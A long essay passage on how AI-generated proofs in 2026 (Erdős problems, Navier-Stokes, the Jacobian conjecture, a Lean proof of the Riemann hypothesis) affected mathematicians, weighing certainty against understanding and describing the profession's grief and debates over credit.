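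Tao suggests a strict remedy, which is to make the test he proposed at Stanford a condition of publication. To publish a result, even one with a formal proof, people would have to be able to give a talk on it. This rule would help journals by protecting referees and rewarding people for understanding their own papers, but applying it to everybody would go too far. Many number theorists have proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, so they have good reason to want to know that it is true, whether or not anyone can explain the proof.

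By autumn Tao was more alarmed. He had planned a public lecture at Caltech, called "Machine Assisted Proof", more than a year in advance. He changed it significantly in light of recent events, as he explains in the blog post *Math 2.0* (2026), and gave it on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release. His slides, also called *Math 2.0* (2026), describe problem solving as a proxy that was largely accurate when proofs were scarce but has become misaligned now that they are abundant. "Further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful," he told the audience, meaning harmful to the long-term health of mathematics.

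A correct answer can do harm if it removes the reason to explore the mathematics around a problem. Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people find their way but are not the destination, The Indian Express reports. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University gave Quanta Magazine a historical example. People who tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem had to work with larger number systems, and discovered that numbers there can break down into factors in more than one way. Among the whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes only as 2 × 3, but among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, it is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's theorem that failed because he had assumed unique factorisation in a related system. Efforts to understand such failures helped to create the theory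 of number fields, which OpenAI's model relied on in 2026 to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture. If a machine had told Lamé that Fermat was right without explaining why, mathematicians would have had one less reason to develop that theory.

The unit distance result also counts against Tao's argument, because the machine's answer sent people exploring and led them to the sum-product counterexample. A quick answer seems to do harm when people get no ideas from it, or when they lose interest because the problem no longer carries a reward. Tao adds in his slides that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation, so mathematicians still have plenty of open problems to guide them. By "Math 2.0" he means a future in which mathematicians use AI to support their community and improve their understanding, rather than give it up. In November he told an audience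 at Harvard that the future was "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

### Bessis's charge against his own profession

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks mathematicians are partly to blame. In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, he wrote, "We sold a bogus idea of math to billions of people." By this he meant the idea that mathematics consists of deriving theorems from axioms by fixed rules. The intuition people use to choose which definitions to try and to understand what a theorem means stayed out of the curriculum, and mathematicians learned to treat it as private. Bessis quotes the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds".

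Bessis offers his own career as an example. He believes his most original contribution was a pair of definitions, after which the theorems came easily, but he made his name by using one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture. Judging people by their theorems was fair enough while the same person had to produce both, and he admits that it protected the profession against favouritism. He fears that AI companies will now collect the rewards for theorems and leave the rest of the work unrewarded.

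He saw this happen to the volunteers who build Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. They had spent years formalising Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A startup called Math, Inc. drew on their work, went silent and then announced that its AI had finished the job. Other projects could not use the AI's 200,000 lines of code as written, and whoever rewrote them would get no credit for being first. Jaffe and Quinn had described a similar problem.

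"Billions" is an exaggeration if it means that mathematicians ran a campaign, but billions of people did learn at school that mathematics means getting the right answer. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay replied that 99% of the planet has no idea what mathematicians do and never did, and that colleagues don't behave as Bessis describes. The charge is stronger still when applied to the profession itself. Vakil says that human understanding is what mathematicians have always valued, and Thurston's essay shows that this idea is older than the debate over AI. But their hiring and prizes are better evidence of what they valued in practice, and a professor writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* after 45 years in the subject agrees that solutions and proofs came to carry more prestige than understanding.

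Bessis also foresaw how the misunderstanding would hurt mathematicians. He imagined that within a year an AI company would produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians who called it unintelligible would look like sore losers. He didn't expect events to happen exactly this way. The real proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

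### The Economist's reply

After the October release, The Economist ran an editorial on these complaints, which cna.gr published in Greek. The magazine detected some special pleading. It argued that academics have no more right than any other profession to dictate how knowledge is produced, since everyone benefits from the search for truth. If careers depend on proving things, universities can reorganise those careers so that machines produce proofs and people study them. The magazine also argued that scientists should not treat understanding as sacred at the expense of results, since people take paracetamol for headaches even though nobody fully understands how it works.

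The Economist is correct about rights. Erdős published his problems for anyone to solve, and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to try. But Thurston, Tao and Bessis are mostly arguing about what their own profession should reward, which is for the profession to decide. Tao was talking about the use of AI in mathematics when he told the July congress that "we set the rules on what's acceptable or not" (quoted in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*). Mathematicians can reasonably set such rules for the journals and degrees they run, but not for what a company does with its own computers.

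Mathematicians also complain about labour, which The Economist's talk of a guild leaves out. A company that publishes hundreds of unverified proofs leaves other people to check them. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that researchers should not have to do this "unpaid labour", particularly when the proofs may not have been written for human readers.

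The paracetamol comparison works for someone who only wants to use a theorem. Clinical trials show that the drug relieves pain, and a Lean certificate shows that the theorem is true, so neither user needs to know why. The comparison works less well for someone who has to apply the mathematics to a new situation. IT之家's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that Tao gave the example of a power grid in a talk at UCLA on 16 October. An AI system could find a solution that is perfect for the mathematical model of the grid but wrong for the grid itself, and only someone who understands the model would notice. The professor writing for CNA gives the example of faster MRI scans, which depend on a method for reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Its inventors needed a deep understanding of several areas of mathematics, and they had to think to ask whether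 so few measurements could be enough.

The Economist concedes much of this. It says it would be reckless to keep paying for what the machines do if nobody understands it, and argues that informed people should direct and supervise AI research even though this will slow progress. It also proposes giving prestige and promotion to scientists who study, verify and teach what AI produces, a proposal close to Tao's.

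## Is a proof that nobody understands a gain for mathematics?

Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, finds the AI proofs she has examined inelegant and hard to learn from. According to ot.gr, the website of Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, she thinks this is because companies train their models to find answers, not to help people understand them. She wants mathematicians to turn such proofs into something clearer that shows what makes the results true. Tao gives another reason in Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language*. People usually plan a hard argument before they start on the details, while language models work out what comes next as they go. He compares their output to "improv dialogue rather than scripted text".

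Hindustan Times reports that many people at the Royal Society meeting criticised AI companies for flooding the field with papers that human readers can barely understand, and said that secrecy about other results could create an illusion of progress.

Some AI results are much easier to learn from than others. Geordie Williamson gave the Guardian two examples, about a month apart, from Levent Alpöge's work at Anthropic. Mathematicians quickly understood the first, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The second was a great advance on Hadamard matrices that came with no indication of how it was achieved.

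### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points using polynomial formulas, which involve only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map is F(x, y) = (x + y², y). It sends the point (3, 2) to (7, 2), and the map (x, y) → (x − y², y) sends it back. The second map undoes the first at every point and is also polynomial.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes the space near each point. To find it for F, differentiate each output with respect to x and then y, and put the four results in a square:

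```
1   2y
0    1
```

The determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point, so F preserves areas. The map (x, y) → (x², y) has determinant 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0. It folds the plane along that line and sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so no formula can recover the original point from the result.

According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere always has a polynomial inverse. The one-variable case is easy because a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. Several mathematicians, some of them famous, announced proofs that turned out to have subtle errors.

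Alpöge's counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional version is still open, although computations have confirmed it for polynomials of degree up to 100. A map with a constant non-zero determinant has no folds, but it might still send two distant points to the same place. Mathematicians already knew that any counterexample would have to do this. A reader can check one by computing the determinant and putting two such points into the formula to confirm that the results match. The formula was short enough for Alpöge to post it on X.

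Williamson thinks the counterexample showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, says it "tells us essentially nothing", except that there are a lot of polynomials and that machines can check them more easily than people can, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. Blumberg is right that a formula on its own doesn't explain why the conjecture fails. But it rules out a general proof, and it is small enough that mathematicians can take it apart and vary it, which may help with the two-dimensional case.

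### Hadamard matrices

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. The 2-by-2 case is

```
1    1
1   −1
```

where the rows agree in the first column and differ in the second. Four copies of this grid, with the signs reversed in the bottom right one, make a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix:

```
1    1    1    1
1   −1    1   −1
1    1   −1   −1
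1   −1   −1    1
```

Repeating the step gives sizes 8, 16, 32 and so on. Other sizes are harder, and most are impossible. Suppose a Hadamard matrix has n rows, with n at least 3. Reversing all the signs in a column doesn't change where two rows agree, so we can reverse columns until the first row contains only 1s. Each of the other rows then has exactly n/2 1s. Pick two of these rows and let a be the number of columns where both have a 1. One has a 1 where the other has −1 in n/2 − a columns, and the opposite is true in another n/2 − a. The two rows differ in n/2 columns in total, so 2(n/2 − a) = n/2, which gives a = n/4. Since a is a whole number, n must be a multiple of four.

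The Hadamard conjecture says that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Nobody had a method that worked for all of them. In 2005 Hadi Kharaghani and Behruz Tayfeh-Rezaie published a matrix of size 428 that they had found with a computer, which left 668 as the smallest undecided size.

Progress on this conjecture can teach people very little. Anyone with a computer can check a 668-by-668 matrix by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, but a matrix that passes doesn't show how to build one of size 672 or 676. One counterexample was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but one more Hadamard matrix is a single case of something people already expected to be true. To learn from it, they would need to know the method, and Williamson complains that they were given no clue to it in August.

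### Seventeen million lines

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. Their Lean code fills 175,187 files, and Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The proof is almost certainly correct. The specialists who checked it confirmed that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its core checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

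The 250,000-page length that many newspapers gave for the proof was a joke. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted this on X on 23 November and apologised. He also conceded that the Lean code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* cites Tao's remark that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof. Tao compared what Alpöge and Claude had done to strip-mining, which extracts everything valuable and leaves the landscape "barren afterwards". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the object of mathematics is to ask why, and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.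 It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions and a more hopeful one from the Fields medallist James Maynard, who thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

Some understanding of the proof came quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000, roughly one for every 230 in the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked the 76,000-line version, has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

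The main idea comes from a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago, for number systems built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove cases of it. He constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each point accounts for 50 of them, there can be at most 20 points.

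Repeated zeros of a polynomial are easy to detect because its derivative is zero there too, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. In his announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that Claude got around this with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link imitates one repetition of a zero. To study the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X links, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

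Rubinstein's outline shows how this leads to a contradiction between divisibility and size. In a simple case of the same reasoning, a positive whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576, so anyone who proves that such a number is less than a million has assumed something false. The Riemann proof does this with much more complicated objects, and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions.

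Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Rubinstein's outline suggests that the proof contains such a connection. Tao's strip-mining comparison therefore fits the 17 million lines that Alpöge released better than what people knew ten days later. But a 15-step outline is still far from a proof that a specialist could teach.

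### What certainty is worth

Few mathematicians had doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. She considers its truth almost the least interesting part of the news, and is more interested in the new links between areas of mathematics that may be hidden in the code.

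But certainty is useful even to people who never look at the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number n is prime. It does a short calculation with n and a smaller number, called the base. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number fails with at least one. Eric Bach later showed that if a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number fails with some base no larger than 2(ln n)². For a number with 100 digits, that means at most about 106,000 bases. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised version that the test needs, so a number that passes with all of these bases is now certainly prime. The practical gain is small, since there were already other ways to prove that large numbers are prime, but every other theorem that depended on the same assumption is now certain too.

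In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to apply it. He is thinking of knowledge in general, and Miller's test is an exception because people can use it and leave the proof to Lean.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, makes a stronger case against unreadable proofs. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". Technical debt is a programmer's term for the extra work that a quick, messy solution creates later. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about sums of whole numbers. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but other mathematicians still do not fully understand it, so it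 has had little of the effect that such a proof should have.

Mochizuki released his papers without a formal proof, so people who couldn't follow them had no other reason to trust the result. The Riemann proof was formally certified, so people can trust the result without following the argument. A certified proof that nobody understands is therefore worth more than Cohn's example suggests, because mathematicians can safely build on the theorem. Cohn's argument applies better to the proof's method, which mathematicians can't reuse until somebody explains it.

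### AI results that people have absorbed

Specialists already understand some of this year's AI proofs. One settles a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum computers. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after reading T bits of its input. The probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer could then read that bit and keep reading the most influential bit that remains. After a moderate number of reads, the remaining bits would hardly matter for most inputs, and the computer could guess the answer.

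In early November, the research system of the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an internal Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson reported in his blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had read and understood it. They already knew what the result would imply, which must have helped them to read the proof.

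The faster method of multiplying matrices in OpenAI's October release is another example. The school method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. By repeatedly splitting large matrices into four smaller ones, he reduced the work for n-by-n matrices from about n³ steps to about n^2.81. Decades of research brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model brought it to 2.25. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since proved the 2.25 bound again. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that 2.25 is the exact value. Many researchers had expected 2, so they now have a good reason to study why the exponent is higher.

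An AI result can also help people when it falls short of its target. In late July, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried more than 600 approaches without success, but then made a large advance on a related problem, which Anthropic published on 10 August. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed the result by a different and more intuitive route, and went further. Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines that dig a treasure out of an archaeological site, and himself to the archaeologists who want to know how it got there. His case is close to Tao's strip-mining comparison, except that he still found more to discover after Claude had finished.

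### Earlier proofs by computer

Mathematicians faced a similar problem fifty years ago with the four-colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that it can't contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would always lead to a four-colouring of the whole. Therefore no map needs five colours.

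Two decades later Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof of the same kind, with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof. Their work made the theorem easier to check and removed the remaining doubts, but nearly fifty years after the first proof, nobody had found one that people could follow without a computer. Mathematicians could still use the theorem. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to settle the next case of Hugo Hadwiger's conjecture about colouring networks, and they only needed to know that the theorem was true.

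Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998 had a similar history. His later formal proof gave mathematicians certainty, but no simpler explanation of why the usual way of stacking oranges is the best. Maryna Viazovska did find a clearer idea for the corresponding problem in eight dimensions, which she solved in 2016 in about twenty pages. Cohn, who had tried to solve it for many years, says her solution opened up many lines of work to which he could contribute. But eight dimensions are unusually favourable, and her method did not give a short proof of the Kepler conjecture.

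People can also learn from the work of formalising a proof. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze asked the Lean community in 2020 to check a proof because nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it. The community confirmed it after half a year. While leading the project, Johan Commelin found that the argument did not need one of the deep results Scholze had used. When AI agents do the formalising, people may learn that a proof is correct without making discoveries like Commelin's.

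These precedents suggest that a theorem can be useful long before anyone understands why it is true, and that a good explanation may never come. They are a less reliable guide to how long it takes to simplify a proof. Robertson and his colleagues needed about twenty years to improve on Appel and Haken's proof, while the first major reduction of the Riemann proof took five days.

### Do people return to solved problems?

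Mathematicians have had little reward for producing better proofs. Cohn says they get less credit for polishing a discovery than the discoverer gets for making it, even if they understand it better, though he expects this to change. Bessis has seen the effect with a theorem of his own, which he added to a slide as an informal remark just before his last invited conference talk. He hoped that a younger mathematician would write out the proof, but he now thinks adding it was a mistake, because by claiming the result he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

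Tao (2026) raised the same worry about the Navier-Stokes problem on the social network Mastodon on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. He warned that an AI solution might contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. He said the answer would make little difference to weather forecasts or other practical work on fluids, where people already know what their computer models can and can't do. If Tao is right, most of the problem's value lay in the methods that people would have had to invent to solve it.

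OpenAI's 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin compared the achievement to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest rather than climbing it. Tao wrote afterwards that the problem had been solved but that "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located" had been lost (The Straits Times, *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, 2026).

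Yet people kept working on Navier-Stokes. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the equations break down without any outside force on the fluid. This is only weak evidence against Tao, because they had been working on the problem before OpenAI solved it, and because a stronger theorem still earns credit for being first, whereas a clearer proof of the old one would not.

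A better test may be what happens to Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. It runs to more than 900 pages and was unfinished when Alpöge made his announcement. According to thezvi, Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. A year ago, specialists would have had a strong incentive to help repair it, but now that the theorem is certain, they would need to be interested in the method itself.

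Mathematicians can give their highest honours to a new proof of an old theorem, at least when the theorem is famous enough. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below any large number. Both proofs used the theory of complex functions. Half a century later Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoided it, and Selberg won a Fields Medal in 1950 partly for this work.

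Students at the California Institute of Technology are trying to create such an incentive on a smaller scale. They had planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. After thousands of people signed a letter against it, the organisers agreed with some of their critics to look for new proofs of old results instead. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that one proof they considered is more than 250 pages long and fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Under the new plan, some teams would spend a further two months rewriting their results with mentors. About 2,000 people had applied to take part or judge.

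### Can AI write the readable version?

People have little incentive to explain AI's proofs, but that would matter much less if AI could explain them well itself. In September, Cohn thought current models were much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. He said their proofs were often cryptic and needlessly complicated, though they might contain important new ideas. He added that human proofs often go through a similar stage, but mathematicians try not to leave them that way.

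OpenAI's two manuscripts on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis support his view. The first, dated 30 September, shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The second, dated 5 October, proves only the weaker bound of 11/12, but people edited it to make it more readable, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier work with Radziwiłł contributed to the argument, said later that month that he believed the second manuscript was correct. Specialists were still reviewing the edited text.

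The August paper on the zeta function is a better example of AI writing. Anthropic says that Claude volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the result, put it in context and took responsibility for how it was communicated. The paper, which lists Claude as its author, opens with Riemann's eight-page memoir of 1859 and introduces the zeta function before presenting the new result, much as a human paper would. But a good introduction is easier to write than a good explanation of a difficult step, and Lamzouri still found a more intuitive argument.

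The Riemann proof is the hardest test so far. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that he expected mathematicians to reduce it to a readable version of fewer than 10,000 pages, possibly fewer than 1,000. By the end of November, two long versions existed in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155 pages prepared by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full. Rubinstein, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, had written a 265-page account, but it still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

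AI can shorten a formal proof very quickly. A program can count the lines, and Lean can confirm that the proof is still correct. There is no similar check for explanations, because only a reader can tell whether a paragraph has made a step clear, and readers need much longer than five days for a text of more than a thousand pages.

The method may also spread before anyone has finished reading the proof. According to Root.cz, Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended Alpöge's argument to a wider family of zeta functions, attached to certain number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the new Lean code compiles and assumes exactly three outside theorems, but somebody still has to compare its statements of those theorems with the published versions.

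## Why were mathematicians so distressed?

Jon Keating, who co-organised the Royal Society meeting, told the Guardian that mathematicians felt flooded and almost besieged in the weeks before it, according to ot.gr. Bryna Kra and Hugo Duminil-Copin also gave interviews, but neither is known to have taken part in the meeting. Days after the Riemann proof, Kra said that people now wake up every day wondering what has been solved this time. The article also reports that younger researchers worry most, but ot.gr's version names none of them.

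The rawest reactions came in the first few days after OpenAI published its papers. The mood at the Royal Society meeting seems to have been calmer. Scholars of all ages filled the hall, and some had to stand. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) describes a mood of "real focus" that was not entirely gloomy, with time for technical discussion of recent number theory. By then people had had three weeks to absorb the October release, and Green and Keating had asked them to look for a "constructive path".

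### The first days after the October release

Duminil-Copin cried on the night of the release and woke his daughter. He said OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* reports that the papers answered 16 questions he had worked on for years. He had expected a few of his problems to be solved eventually, but Daily Maverick reports that OpenAI had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in a lecture, paper or grant proposal, and that he described himself as paralysed.

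His field is the study of phase transitions, which are sudden changes in a system as some quantity passes a critical value. In one model, called percolation, each pipe in an endless square grid is open with probability p and otherwise blocked. Water poured in at any point can reach only a limited region if p is one half or less, but if p is even slightly higher, the grid contains an infinite network of open pipes. The model is easy to describe, but proving what happens at or near the critical value can take years, and nobody has a formula for the critical value in three dimensions.

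Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, a well-known writer on mathematics, admitted to breaking down in several interviews. Timothy Gowers compared mathematicians to people standing on a beach waiting for a tsunami.

The largest collection of reactions is on a blog called Proofs and Prompts. Four mathematicians (Raphael Appenzeller, Francesco Fournier-Facio, Simon Machado and Anand Rao Tadipatri) had started it as a public forum on AI and mathematics, as Tasmin Chu explains in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*. Two days after the release, the hosts published *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which they called a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". Contributors signed without their university or career stage to show solidarity.

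### What people had lost

Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone-Higman conjecture, which is about groups. A group is a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. For some infinite groups, no algorithm can determine, for every sequence of moves, whether it brings everything back to the start. According to the conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, a group built from finitely many basic moves has such an algorithm exactly when it sits inside a larger group that is simple and can be completely described by a finite list of moves and rules. In a simple group, adding any rule that doesn't already hold makes every move do nothing.

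Half of the conjecture is easy to prove. Given a sequence of moves in such a larger group, run two searches at once:

- The first search tries to derive from the rules that the sequence leads back to the start. If it does lead back, this search eventually succeeds.
- The second search adds "this sequence leads back to the start" as a new rule, and tries to derive that every move does nothing. If the sequence doesn't lead back, the new rule is false in the group. Because the group is simple, the false rule makes it collapse, and this search eventually succeeds.

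One of the searches always ends, and it gives the answer. The hard half is showing that every group with such an algorithm is contained in a simple group of this kind.

Zaremsky's research group had been making about one breakthrough a year towards proving a theorem. He compared the work to an archaeological dig that was slowly exposing a magnificent dinosaur skeleton, until a trillion-dollar company blasted the site with dynamite, handed over the bones and drove off. OpenAI's proof gave him the theorem but ended his group's gradual work towards it. Chu, who is early in her career, felt much the same about a problem in percolation. She grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it.

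Terence Tao argues that mathematicians can't just ignore OpenAI's papers and carry on, because nobody can unhear a spoiler. Even a mathematician who declines to read a proof can't forget the answer. Before May, anyone who worked on Erdős's unit distance problem had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and most people chose wrongly. Once the answer is known, that part of the work is over. Jordana Cepelewicz, mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, called the release "heartbreaking" for this reason, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*. She said mathematicians often pose problems because they lead to interesting journeys, while AI models "just skip to the end".

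Some of the losses were more practical. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the morning after the release redrafting a research plan that had become obsolete. Such plans usually name open problems that the applicant has a realistic chance of solving, and these are also good targets for an AI model. The new plan had to avoid both the 372 solved families and whatever the next model might solve before the job began. A list of the problems that OpenAI's model had failed to solve would have helped. Henry Wilton complained on Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had disclosed neither how it chose the problems nor how often its attempts failed.

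Tao was horrified that the release had destroyed years of patient work by graduate students and postdocs. EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reports that he also feared people would stop sharing the problems they hoped to work on. He told Bumiller that he was on a "war footing", and he was doing very little mathematics of his own.

Credit for being first matters less in these testimonies than one might expect, given how heavily the profession rewards it. Fear of losing it has led some mathematicians to publish early so that AI can't beat them to a result, and others to stop ending their papers with conjectures in case bots collect them. According to Mint, Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published her theorem on prime gaps before AI companies "contaminated" the problem. But Zaremsky and Chu mourn the work itself. Roman Sauer found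 his own ideas in OpenAI's papers. His favourite trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". He didn't complain about credit, but he was stunned and concluded that mathematicians must "radically expand" their view of what a mathematician is.

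For many contributors, the question of identity was the most painful one. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel felt stabbed in the back. He said that the questions that had guided 46 years of his career were gone and that he was standing among ruins. Nicholas Williams wrote that the era in which "the ability to solve problems was a distinguishing feature of being a mathematician" seemed to be over. Giovanni Mongardi of the University of Bologna imagined his colleagues as priests of a machine god, interpreting its pronouncements for everyone else.

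Richard Schwartz of Brown University had published a short story about a similar future in September. In the story, set in June 2035, one of the last mathematicians at Brown works in a small "AI group" that deciphers obscure texts written by machines. He learns that the Riemann hypothesis has been settled by an influencer who typed the final prompt and admits to understanding none of the proof. Revue21's *Maths et IA* says the hypothesis was actually settled about two months after the story appeared, though by a mathematician. It also attributes some of the distress to wounded pride, borrowing the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of Promethean shame, which people feel when their own inventions outdo them. Pride probably explains part of the reaction, since mathematicians have long enjoyed a reputation for genius, but it doesn't explain why Chu missed the thinking more than the answer, or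 why Humbert had to spend his morning on a new research plan.

People who had yet to find a permanent job feared most for their livelihoods. Henry Bradford worried most that bright young people would no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the craft. Duminil-Copin and Valette were long past looking for a first job, so their grief must have had other causes. Wilton described a loss that the whole profession shares. He wrote that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they give the subject its structure, its long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Much of his post is about OpenAI's conduct, which made many of these losses harder to bear.

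### How many mathematicians felt this way?

People who wrote to Proofs and Prompts chose to do so, and they did it within days of a shock. Someone who shrugged at the news had little reason to send in a reaction. Newspapers then picked out the most striking passages. Daily Maverick compares the collection to a book of condolence, but the six reactions at the top of the post are more varied than that:

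- Tim Santens finds the results almost unbelievable and expects research mathematics to go through a massive transformation.
- Sauer is stunned but wants mathematicians to broaden their role.
- Xiaolei Wu, who woke up to the news on the last day of a national holiday in China, describes a long day of disbelief.
- Williams is sad about the end of an era, but points out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are.
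- Bradford is bewildered and anxious, and still hopes for a bright future.
- Wilton is angry.

None of the six testimonies mentions weeping. They are good evidence of what a mathematician could lose in one night, but not of what share of the profession was grieving.

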